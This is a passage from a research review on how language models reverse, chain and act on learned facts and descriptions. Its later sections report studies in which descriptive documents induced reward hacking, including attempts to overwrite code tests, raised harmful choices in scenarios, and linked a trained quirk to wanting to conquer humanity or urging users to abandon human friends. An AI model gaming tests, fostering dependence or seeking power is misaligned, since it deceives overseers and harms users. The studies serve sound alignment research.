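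Large diffusion models still have trouble with reverse questions. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA-8B on statements that named a person's parent. The model correctly answered 92 percent of questions of the form "Who is A's parent?", but only 46.7 percent of the form "Who is B's child?" and 24.9 percent of the form "Whose parent is B?". It scored 24.5 percent on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as the first question, so unfamiliar wording accounts for at least part of the difficulty.

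### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions may have stored one fact that it can use either way, or two separate facts. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal activity when they answered forward and reverse questions. The activity for a fact and its reverse remained far apart after both kinds of masked training.

A consistent rule could still connect the forward and reverse versions of a fact. The researchers therefore subtracted the activity for each reverse fact from the activity for its forward version, and trained a simple classifier to recognize the result. For the left-to-right model, the classifier could not tell a true reversal from a comparison with an unrelated fact. For the BERT-like model, it confused reversals with other facts about the same source. This suggests that the models stored each direction as a separate entry.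 The evidence is limited because the distances came from only 20 facts. The classifier could also detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated connection might exist.

Experiments that change a stored fact provide stronger evidence. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) edited the weights of two diffusion models so they would give a new answer to a forward question. The table shows how often the models then answered the corresponding reverse question correctly.

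| Model | Before the edit | Forward edit only | Forward and reverse edits | Both edits, fitted to varied wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 22.4% | 22.5% | 42.0% | 63.2% |
| Dream-7B | 20.3% | 20.1% | 73.0% | 83.6% |

The forward edit changed the intended statement about 95 percent of the time but had almost no effect on the reverse question, so the reverse link had to be installed separately. This agrees with the finding about hidden sources, because the forward edit never required the model to predict the source from the new target.

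The same problem could arise with trained behaviors. If a model has learned separate links from Tavik to Orlune and from Orlune to Tavik, retraining one may leave the other unchanged. People sometimes kept an old derived relation after an experimenter changed the links it was derived from, but in these models the two directions may never have depended on each other.

### Networks that do derive the reverse

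Some small networks have learned reverse links that were missing from their training. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained transformers from scratch on invented facts. The training data included both directions of the facts about one group of entities, but only one direction of each fact about another group. Wang and Sun then tested the networks on the missing directions.

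When each entity had its own single symbol, the networks usually ranked the right answer at or near the top. Their average score was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first. When each entity had a two-part name instead, ordinary transformers got none of the reverse facts right.

Wang and Sun suggest two reasons for the failure with names. A network may represent an entity one way when it reads the name and another way when it predicts the name, which resembles Urcuioli's explanation of why pigeons fail symmetry tests. Names that share parts also share weights, so learning about one person can alter what the network has stored about another. A design that predicted representations of entities instead of words could reverse many facts. It did worse when more entities shared parts of their names, and better when each name had a separate place in memory. But Wang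 and Sun had to specify in the design where the network would represent each entity, which would be hard to do for the varied concepts in ordinary text.

Wang and Sun's success with single symbols seems to conflict with what Coda-Forno and colleagues found. The latter also used single symbols and trained a small next-token model on most facts in both directions, but it scored close to zero. Wang and Sun used at least four times as many entities, trained for three million steps and reported the best score from any point in training. These differences may explain the conflict, but neither experiment tested whether they do.

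In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found reversal with names. They trained models with 206 million weights on 1,000 invented families of ten members each. For half of the families, the training text included every relation. For the rest, it left out the facts about fathers and mothers, which the models could work out from those about sons, daughters and spouses.

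All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but those with little weight decay failed on the facts left out of training. With more weight decay, some models still failed, while others answered almost perfectly. The outcome also depended on the random starting point. Shrinking the weights may favor simpler ways of storing facts, as the nuclear norm does in the one-layer analysis.

Kim and colleagues then looked for a mathematical structure that could explain the difference. They represented each person by a list of numbers taken from the model's internal activity, and each relation by a matrix *M*. For a first person *s* and a second person *o*, the product *s*ᵀ*Mo* is a score for how well the relation fits them. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns produces a new matrix that gives the same score with the people in the opposite order. Swapping them in the matrix for "husband" gave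 a good matrix for "wife" in a model that could reverse facts, but not in one that couldn't.

They also edited individual facts. When they gave a woman a new husband, models that could reverse facts usually also named her as the new man's wife and him as the father of her children. Models that could not reverse facts learned the new husband but almost never changed the other two answers. All the models had learned both "husband" and "wife" facts about these families directly, so having both links was not enough for an edit to carry over, and in the successful models the links also depended on each other.

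This is the best evidence that a language model can derive reverse links from what it has stored. But the models learned from short, uniform sentences about a fixed set of eight relations, and half of the families provided complete examples. Kim and colleagues did not test whether large pretrained models store facts this way.

None of the remedies tested on pretrained models has produced the same result. Reverse training and masked training make the model practice the reverse prediction, so they train a second link, even if the model can then use it in new wordings. Identity items come closer to derivation, because no training sentence leads from Bob to Alice. But the successful version states each wife's name in answer to a question about her husband's wife, and the model may answer the test through a shared forward response. A researcher who uses any of these remedies before testing whether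 a behavior spreads backward should therefore count the reverse link as trained. To find out whether the model had connected the two links, the researcher could change the forward link afterward and check whether the reverse link changes too.

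## Joining two separately learned links

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If it learned these facts separately, the question tests whether it can combine them into a link from the song to Ono. In matching-to-sample, this corresponds to getting from A to C after training on A to B and B to C. The inference is combinatorial entailment rather than strict transitivity, because the two relations are different. The reversal curse does not apply, because both links run in the trained direction.

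### Facts taught in separate texts

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this with 693 invented chains of facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data stated each fact in its own question and answer, in 30 different wordings.

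For 450 of the chains, the data also included the two-step question, both with a direct answer and with the reasoning written out. A model could learn how to combine facts from these examples. For the other 243 chains, it saw only the single facts, and the researchers then asked it the two-step questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the new two-step questions when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer directly, all four performed at chance. Llama and Qwen gave the correct cities hardly more probability than random cities from other questions, so there was no sign that they had formed a link too weak to show in their answers.

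Practice at combining facts about some people does not necessarily help a model combine facts about others. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models could answer about 97 percent of questions about single facts but only about 1 percent of two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added texts that combined facts about only some of the people. With the best version of this training, the model answered 76 percent of two-step questions about people who had appeared in the combined texts but not in the two-step questions used for fine-tuning. No version scored above 2 percent on questions about people who had never appeared in combined texts.

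Karmim and colleagues concluded that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts. Even the 76 percent may not reflect derivation, because a text can give the birthday of a person's friend without naming the friend, which trains a direct link from the person to the date. Texts that always named the friend did not help on their own.

### Shared documents and familiar facts

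Balesni and colleagues got better results when they put both facts of a chain in the same training document. Llama 3 8B could then answer some of the two-step questions directly. But this arrangement also puts Russ and Showing in the same text, so next-token training can make "Showing" more probable after "Russ" without relying on the link through Hay. Tonneau's objection about pairings in human experiments also applies here.

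Llama also had some success when one of the facts was already familiar. The researchers taught it facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, and then asked two-step questions, such as who created her favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the familiar ones. It answered roughly 20 percent of the two-step questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. No text could have mentioned these fictional people together with the answers, so this is good evidence that a model can join two links in its weights.

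This result seems to conflict with Karmim and colleagues' claim that a model must see a person in combined texts before it can combine facts about them. Llama had never seen Nadia in such a text, but it had probably seen Scala in many. In the GPT-2 experiment, the friends of the people left out of the combined texts had been left out too. Practice in using the middle item this way may therefore be what matters. If so, a model should carry over more of what it knows to a new name linked to something familiar than to one linked to another new name.

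### Shortcuts through real facts

Questions about real people and places are easier to write, but correct answers to them are harder to interpret. The training data may state that Yoko Ono was married to the performer of "Imagine", in which case the model can recall the answer without joining two facts. A correct answer may also come from an association between Ono and the song, or from a guess at a famous spouse.

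In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such cases from a set of 82,020 two-step questions by testing models with part of each question left out. If a model completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono", it is guessing someone well known. If it gives the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is", it is relying on an association between the song and Ono. These checks removed 10 to 14 percent of the questions, depending on the model, but they cannot detect a memorized answer to the full question.

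Even without shortcuts, models' success depends heavily on the kind of middle item. They do much better when it is a country than when it is a year, as in "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" Models may have had more training in going from countries to other facts. An average over many kinds of questions would hide this difference.

### Why the order of retrieval may matter

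A transformer processes text through a fixed series of layers. At each token, every layer revises a list of numbers that represents what the model has worked out so far. Biran and colleagues copied these lists into another prompt that led the model to describe what they represented. This let them estimate where each item first appeared. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the process for "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" would look roughly like this:

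1. At the word "Imagine", the early layers retrieve the performer. John Lennon becomes detectable there at about layer 9.
2. At about layer 10, information about him starts to reach the last word, "is".
3. At that last word, later layers look up his spouse. Yoko Ono becomes detectable at about layer 14.

These layer numbers are averages over questions that the model answered correctly, and the method often failed to detect an item at all.

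Suppose the model had stored the fact about Lennon's wife only in layer 8. It could answer a direct question about her, because the question would contain Lennon's name. In the two-step question, the model would not retrieve Lennon until layer 9, too late to use the fact in layer 8, so it would fail even though it had stored both facts.

Some evidence supports this explanation. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly about each fact separately but got the combined question wrong, the middle item appeared at about layer 12, compared with layer 9 when it got the combined question right. The item also appeared later in failed cases in three of the other five models, but slightly earlier in the remaining two. The researchers then copied the activation vector from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the layers in between processed it again. This could correct between 32 and 66 percent of the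 failures. But they counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, which gave each question many chances to succeed.

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) compares recalling facts at the same time with recalling them in sequence. Greenblatt asked models to add two numbers they had to recall, such as the ages at which two people died. Without writing out any reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent of these sums right, but it got only 7.3 percent right when asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equaled such a sum. The model can recall the two numbers at the same time, but it cannot look up the element until it has the sum.

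However, the order of the layers cannot be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues point out that if models stored facts in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, but their models performed at chance. They also trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second into layers 12 to 24, and the model still could not combine them even though they were in the right order.

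Longer questions may not follow this order. On four-step questions, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, detected the final answer in Llama 3 8B at about layer 4, before the first middle item appeared at about layer 6. They did not find this reversed order in two-step questions. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. An answer that appears so early might also come from a shortcut, a direct association with words in the question.

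### The middle item as output and input

Balesni and colleagues suspect another obstacle, which is that training doesn't require a model to represent the shared entity the same way in both links. A model that learns "Russ is married to Hay" learns to produce Hay as an output, but when it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to use Hay as an input. Urcuioli's explanation of why pigeons fail symmetry tests involves a similar mismatch.

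Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tried to connect the two roles by adding training items that mapped each middle item to itself. Ma and colleagues used the same kind of identity items against the reversal curse. Small transformers trained from scratch had failed on two-step questions without these items, but after training on them, the models answered nearly all the untrained questions correctly when the first step used only one relation. Accuracy fell as the number of first-step relations rose to nine.

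The nuclear norm, which measures how much a matrix has to store, helps explain this result too. Suppose a one-layer model learns to go from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*. Leaving out the relations and setting the trained numbers to exactly 1 gives this table of support:

| | Output *b* | Output *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Input *a* | 1 | *x* |
| Input *b* | *y* | 1 |

When *xy* is at most 1, the nuclear norm is √(4 + (*x* − *y*)²), which is smallest when *x* equals *y*. Identity items train *b* to support itself, so *y* is 1. The matrix with the smallest norm then also has an *x* of 1, which links *a* directly to *c*. Without identity items, nothing fixes *y* at 1, and in the full model with many chains, *a* then supports the possible answers about equally.

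The model therefore gets the right answer without retrieving *b* along the way. This resembles acquired equivalence in pigeons, because *a* and *b* both lead to *b*. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that another simplified transformer needs identity items to give two-step answers. The items make that model represent *a* and *b* similarly.

Lin, Chen and Xu found similar patterns in standard GPT-2 models. In larger fine-tuned models, correct two-step answers also correlated with a direct association between the first item and the answer. If a model stores the derived relation as a separate link, retraining the link from *b* to *c* might leave the derived relation unchanged.

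Pretrained models have had plenty of practice repeating words, which may partly serve the same purpose as identity items. But that practice was not enough for the models that learned about Russ and Hay.

### Current models without written reasoning

More recent models can join several familiar facts without writing out intermediate steps. Greenblatt tested this with questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. He chose facts that were unlikely to appear together and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

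| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

All the models Greenblatt tested were at or near chance on four steps. Many of the middle items were numbers, so easy middle items such as countries don't fully explain Gemini's score. Greenblatt could not switch Gemini's reasoning off completely, so there is a small chance that it sometimes reasoned without this being visible.

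The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini got only 46 percent of the two-step questions right. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but the model can do extra calculations while it processes them. The filler adds no layers, so a shortage of layers is probably not the only thing that limits these models.

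By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could follow longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 invented questions, with neither model using any reasoning tokens. One question went from Belgrade to the inventor its airport is named after, then to the number of letters in his surname, and then to the element with that atomic number. Other versions started further back, so the model had to work out Belgrade first. The table shows how often each model answered correctly in 20 or 50 attempts.

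| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, then its farthest-downstream capital | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, then the longest river through it | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, then his birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 24 questions, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one. On a separate test of chained lookups, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra made no errors with up to ten steps, while GPT-5.5 averaged 63 percent.

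Research on small models had suggested that long chains would be very hard to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two to four steps. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

Astra's design may give it an advantage. Subramani describes it as a looped transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers more than once. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treats reports about its architecture as rumors. A looped model that retrieved Lennon too late on its first pass could look up his wife on the next. Biran and colleagues produced a similar effect by returning information to earlier layers. OpenAI attributes Astra's ability to greater intelligence. Subramani finds this unsatisfying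 because it does not explain how the model retrieves more facts in sequence.

All these recent tests used facts the models already knew, so they do not show whether Astra could work out where Russ's spouse was born after learning the two facts separately.

### What writing out the middle item changes

A model that can write before it answers might start with "Russ is married to Hay". It then has "Hay" in its context and only has to recall where Hay was born. This second retrieval starts at the first layer, so it no longer matters which layers store the two facts. Writing also connects Hay's two roles, because the model outputs the name and then reads it as input.

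With chain of thought, the model therefore has to use a fact in the prompt rather than combine facts in its weights. Every retrieval follows a trained link, so the model doesn't need a stored link from Russ to Showing. Similarly, a model trained to rhyme about Orlune might rhyme about Tavik only after writing that Tavik is Orlune's old name.

A model that has to answer immediately may fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested this with prompts that gave three people's birth years and stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, got about 50 percent right, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the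 prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Larger and more extensively trained models can do much better. Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly when Greenblatt gave it tables of all the facts it needed and repeated the tables and the question.

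## Behaving as a description says

Most experiments on reversed and chained links have asked models for facts. To study dispositions, researchers also need to know whether a model that has only read about a behavior will behave that way. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues ran the first clear test of this in *Taken out of context* (2023).

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot responds in German to all questions". The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then prompted the models to answer English questions as Pangolin. The prompt did not mention German, so a model could succeed only by using what it had learned in training. They call this out-of-context reasoning.

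### Seven invented chatbots

The researchers tested seven chatbots, each with its own behavior. At first, the training data described each chatbot in a single sentence, repeated 300 times. After fine-tuning on this data, the largest version of GPT-3 behaved as described at most 6 percent of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots. It scored 2 percent without fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring.

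ChatGPT then wrote 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". This raised the average to 17 percent. Adding 50 sample conversations for each of three other chatbots, whose descriptions were also in the data, raised it to 37 percent. The sample conversations did not help without the paraphrases.

The repeated sentence may have failed because the model learned to reproduce it without connecting Pangolin with German in any other context. The order of the name and the behavior is unlikely to explain the failure, because the sentence already put the name first.

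The average of 37 percent also hides large differences between behaviors:

| Chatbot | Described behavior | GPT-3's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 10% |
| Narwhal | Says whether a text is positive or negative | 10% |
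| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% |

Quokka's perfect score is weak evidence of acting on a description, because the model only had to repeat a phrase it had memorized. Raccoon and Aardvark are more convincing, because the model had to work out a different answer for each question. Pangolin, the best-known example from this research, failed completely in this version of the test, although the wording of the prompt made a large difference in other versions.

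The models were better at describing the chatbots than at behaving like them. With enough training data, even the smallest version of GPT-3 could reliably answer newly worded questions about what each chatbot did. Larger models were better at acting on the descriptions. Small models also did worse when the prompt told them what to do, so part of the larger models' advantage was that they were better at the tasks themselves. Testing only whether the models could describe the chatbots would have greatly overestimated how often the models would behave like them.

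A description can also influence a model when the training examples conflict with it. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained models on general statements that contradicted the patterns in their examples, and the statements still shifted the models' predictions. Further tests indicated that the models were not simply matching words in the prompt to words in the statements. The effect grew only slightly with model size.

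### A chatbot known by another name

Berglund and colleagues made the test harder by leaving the chatbot's name out of the prompt. They added documents that linked each chatbot to two aliases, or other descriptions of it. Pangolin's were the invented company that had released it, Latent, and the amount of text it could read at once. No document mentioned both an alias and the chatbot's behavior. They then asked the models to answer as, for example, Latent's AI assistant.

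This experiment tests transfer of function. The training data associated German answers with Pangolin and linked Pangolin to Latent, and the models were then tested on whether they would answer in German in response to Latent. The models were trained only on descriptions of the behavior, whereas participants in the experiments with people had usually practiced the response or experienced the shock.

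The model needs one link from Latent to Pangolin and another from Pangolin to German. "Latent released Pangolin" and "Pangolin answers in German" train both links in the required direction. If the documents had said only that Pangolin came from Latent, the model would have needed the reverse of a trained link. The actual documents varied in wording. One sentence mentioned the amount of text Pangolin could read, then Pangolin, then Latent, so it trained a useful link to Pangolin from the first alias but not from the second.

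Llama-13B had the best average score, at only 9 percent. The models had trouble even without a reversal, as later models did with two-step questions about newly learned facts.

With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, while scores on the other behaviors were mostly close to zero. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the German answers. To rule out a general drift toward German, one would also want to know how often the same models answered in German when the prompt named another chatbot's company.

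The training data also helped the models by giving them practice at connecting an alias to a behavior for other chatbots. For the three chatbots with sample conversations, it included examples that reasoned in writing from the alias to the name and then to the behavior. The test prompts did not ask for such reasoning, and the researchers found none in the samples of answers they checked.

Owain Evans, who worked on the Pangolin experiments, notes in a 2026 reading list, *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, that GPT-3 was much weaker than recent models at combining facts. The 9 percent is therefore a poor guide to what a current model would do. GPT-6 Astra's strong results with familiar facts do not show this either, because they involved no change in behavior.

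### Finding a reward through a description

A description can also affect what a model learns from rewards. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-7B on descriptions of ten chatbots, and another on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning, in which they had to say how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review. The reward was

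*R* = *s* + 10*g*,

where *s* is a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the review was, and *g* is 1 for a review in German and 0 for any other. A German review therefore earned at least ten times as much as an English one, but nothing in the prompt hinted at this.

The copy that had not read about Pangolin learned to write more positive reviews, but it never discovered the reward for German, and its average reward leveled off at 0.94. The copy that had read about Pangolin discovered the reward for German quickly. After 500 training steps, it answered in German 88 percent of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. The researchers ran this stage 50 times for each copy.

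Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that a model already gives sometimes. In the earlier test with seven chatbots, Llama-7B answered as Pangolin in German about 9 percent of the time. This rate is low for a model expected to follow the description, but high enough for rewards to make German the usual response. A description with little visible effect before training can therefore strongly affect how a model behaves once it starts receiving rewards.

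This experiment comes close to the two-copy comparison that can isolate the effect of a link, but the second copy had not read about any German-speaking chatbot. A stricter comparison would have used a copy that had read the same descriptions with another chatbot's name in them. This would have shown whether the link to Pangolin mattered or whether reading about German answers was enough.

The researchers also checked whether the trained model answered in German when prompted as other chatbots. They tried Barracuda, which the data described as speaking French, and Narwhal, which spoke Spanish in this experiment. German became more common for both, but the increase was about ten times smaller for Barracuda than for Pangolin, and smaller still for Narwhal. The main text of *Taken out of context* describes this as a tendency to answer in German even as other chatbots, which makes the effect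 sound larger than it was.

The disposition had spread a little beyond Pangolin but remained mostly limited to it. The data contained no statement that the other chatbots were related to Pangolin, so the small increase looks more like general drift than transfer along a link. Narwhal's use of Spanish also rose, from 0.01 to 0.15 percent. Rewarding the model for following one description may have made it slightly more likely to follow another, but such a small change is weak evidence of this.

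### Descriptions of real assistants

Ordinary text about AI systems contains conflicting claims, so a model's behavior may depend on which ones it accepts. In another experiment by Berglund and colleagues, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the training data also included an unsourced description that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers asked GPT-3 what the other 20 chatbots did. When the more reliable outlet matched about 75 percent of the unsourced descriptions, GPT-3 gave that outlet's version for 92 percent of the new chatbots. GPT-3 only had to state what the chatbots did, and early tests of whether it would also act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

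Later experiments used stronger models and behaviors that matter more for safety. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) studied models from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as exaggerating a phone's features because the user asked for a persuasive review. The researchers generated one set of documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking and another that said it never did this. Neither set included examples of the behavior.

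The table shows how often two of the models reward-hacked, in percent.

| Model | Before training on the documents | After "Claude never does this" | After "Claude often does this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of a series of test models | 4.7 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Haiku, a smaller Claude model | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.2 |

Both sets of documents used terms related to reward hacking about equally often, so the difference between the last two columns is probably due to what the documents claimed about Claude and not simply to their topic. The results were less consistent in smaller test models. One showed no increase after the documents about frequent reward hacking, and another showed no decrease after the documents that denied it.

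The test also required a model to apply statements about Claude to its own work, whereas Berglund and colleagues had told their models which chatbot or alias to answer as. The models could write notes before answering, so they may have recalled the documents in those notes. When Hu and colleagues made the models answer political questions without notes, the documents still had some effect on how often they agreed with the user's views.

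Most of these effects weakened after the kind of training developers normally use to make a model helpful and harmless. Before that later training, the Haiku model trained on documents about frequent reward hacking tried to overwrite the tests for its code in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for a model not trained on the documents. Afterward, the rate was zero or indistinguishable from zero. Smaller effects on reward hacking and agreement with users remained after some versions of the later training.

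Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put the descriptions into pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text and varied what the text said about AI. In two versions, about 1 percent of the text was generated documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly in difficult situations. The researchers then told each model it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with one safe option and one harmful one.

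| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column reports the harder test. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations similar to each scenario in the first group, so a model could do well by recalling what an AI had done in a similar case. They generated no documents for the second group, yet the documents about well-behaved AI reduced harmful choices there too. The documents about badly behaved AI had no effect on the second group and only a small effect on the first, where the model ended up at about the 50 percent expected from guessing.

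Unlike a bare description such as "Pangolin answers in German", these documents often contained stories in which an AI chose one action and explained why it had avoided the other, which made them closer to third-person examples. The effect of the positive documents also lasted. After identical further training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the harmful option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

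Tice and colleagues had the models choose between two written options in these scenarios and did not test them in open conversation. Such a choice shows less about a disposition than free behavior does. Their experiment and the one by Hu and colleagues show that descriptions can change how newer models behave. Neither experiment included an alias, so they don't show whether such a change extends to an item that the model can connect with the description only through another document.

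### Inferring what the examples have in common

A model can also infer a description from examples when the training data never states it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of some cities, including Paris, with labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these hidden cities and well-known cities. No single distance identified a hidden city, and the training data left out all known cities within 2,000 kilometers of it. The model named the right city 56 percent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning.

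The model could also use what it knew about the real city. When asked to choose a food commonly eaten in one of the hidden cities, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 57 percent, even though the other options were foods from neighboring countries. It had therefore linked "City 50337" to what it knew about Paris, although no training text connected the two names. This resembles acquired equivalence in pigeons, because the model had learned the same distances for both names.

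In another task, the model saw only inputs and outputs of unnamed mathematical functions. It could often write down a function's definition and work out an input from an output, even though training had always given the input first. This need not conflict with the reversal curse, because a model that has learned that a function adds 14 can use its general knowledge of arithmetic to subtract 14, while no general knowledge would lead it from an invented film to its director's name.

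GPT-3.5 did worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, without letting it write out its reasoning, than after fine-tuning. This is the opposite of what happened with reversed facts, and it suggests that the model identified the city during fine-tuning rather than when it answered the question. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two models.

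The effect depends on how researchers train the model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks with Google's Gemma 3 12B. When they fine-tuned every layer, the model could barely answer the new questions. Fine-tuning a single layer worked well for a function that multiplied by three and added two, and somewhat for the cities. They suggest that successful fine-tuning mostly pushes the model toward a concept it already has.

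### Recognizing a described chatbot by its behavior

Treutlein and colleagues gave their models examples without a description. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model that has read descriptions of several chatbots can tell which one produced a set of answers. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. Pangolin answered in German, Albatross gave incorrect yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words that began with vowels. They then showed the models conversations in which the assistant had behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked for the assistant's name and how it behaved.

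After one or more German answers, GPT-4o identified itself as Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time. It had already done so 49 percent of the time before seeing any answers, so the German answers increased a strong existing preference for that name. GPT-4o did not reliably identify either of the other two chatbots. It even named Axolotl less often after seeing answers full of words beginning with vowels. GPT-4o mini did not succeed with any of the three.

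The researchers had trained the models to link German to Pangolin as well as Pangolin to German, since some training questions asked which chatbot answered in German, with Pangolin as the answer. A model still had to recognize an answer in German as the behavior in the descriptions. Recognizing German is easy, but a model may not detect that nearly every word in an answer begins with a vowel. Recognition was not the only obstacle, because the models described the chatbots' behavior correctly more often than they named the chatbots.

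Imran and colleagues also tested whether training a model on a description makes the described behavior easier to train. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with more and more words that began with vowels, without mentioning Axolotl. Only one copy had first been trained on the descriptions of the three chatbots. That copy took four rounds to reach an average of 50 percent of words beginning with vowels, while the other took all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no clear difference.

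This agrees with the experiment on film reviews, in which a description helped a model find a rewarded behavior, but the comparison is weaker. The second copy of GPT-4o had received no preliminary fine-tuning, and the descriptions had also taught the first copy to give shorter answers, which may make it easier to use mostly words that begin with vowels. A copy fine-tuned on descriptions of other chatbots would have been a better comparison.

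Imran and colleagues also asked the first copy for its name after each round. It called itself Axolotl more often in the early rounds, as expected if it had recognized the behavior. The rate generally fell from the third round, and by the sixth it was below its starting level, even though the model was using more words that began with vowels than before. The model therefore did not have to keep identifying itself as Axolotl to behave like Axolotl. The later training may have made it forget the descriptions.

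The descriptions gave each of these chatbots only one behavior. If practicing a behavior makes a model act more like a character it has read about, the character's other behaviors might appear too. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tests this by describing a character with two behaviors, training a model on one and measuring the other.

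## Training one behavior and getting a linked one

*Behavioral Couplings* reports experiments with three invented characters, each with two behaviors that have no obvious connection. Neither the training examples nor the test questions called for any mention of the character.

| Character | Behavior trained | Linked behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Names the owl as its favorite animal | Names the acacia as its favorite tree |
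| Quanquer | Is most interested in quantum mechanics and quantum computing | Wants to conquer humanity |
| Ducky | Explains science in the voice of a rubber duck | Urges people to give up human friends and rely on it instead |

### From documents to behavior

For each character, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,000 documents of roughly 400 to 800 words, in styles including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed these with about as many words of ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and GPT OSS 20B on the mixture. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed one behavior. For Acaciawl, every question asked in some way about the model's favorite animal, and every answer named the owl.

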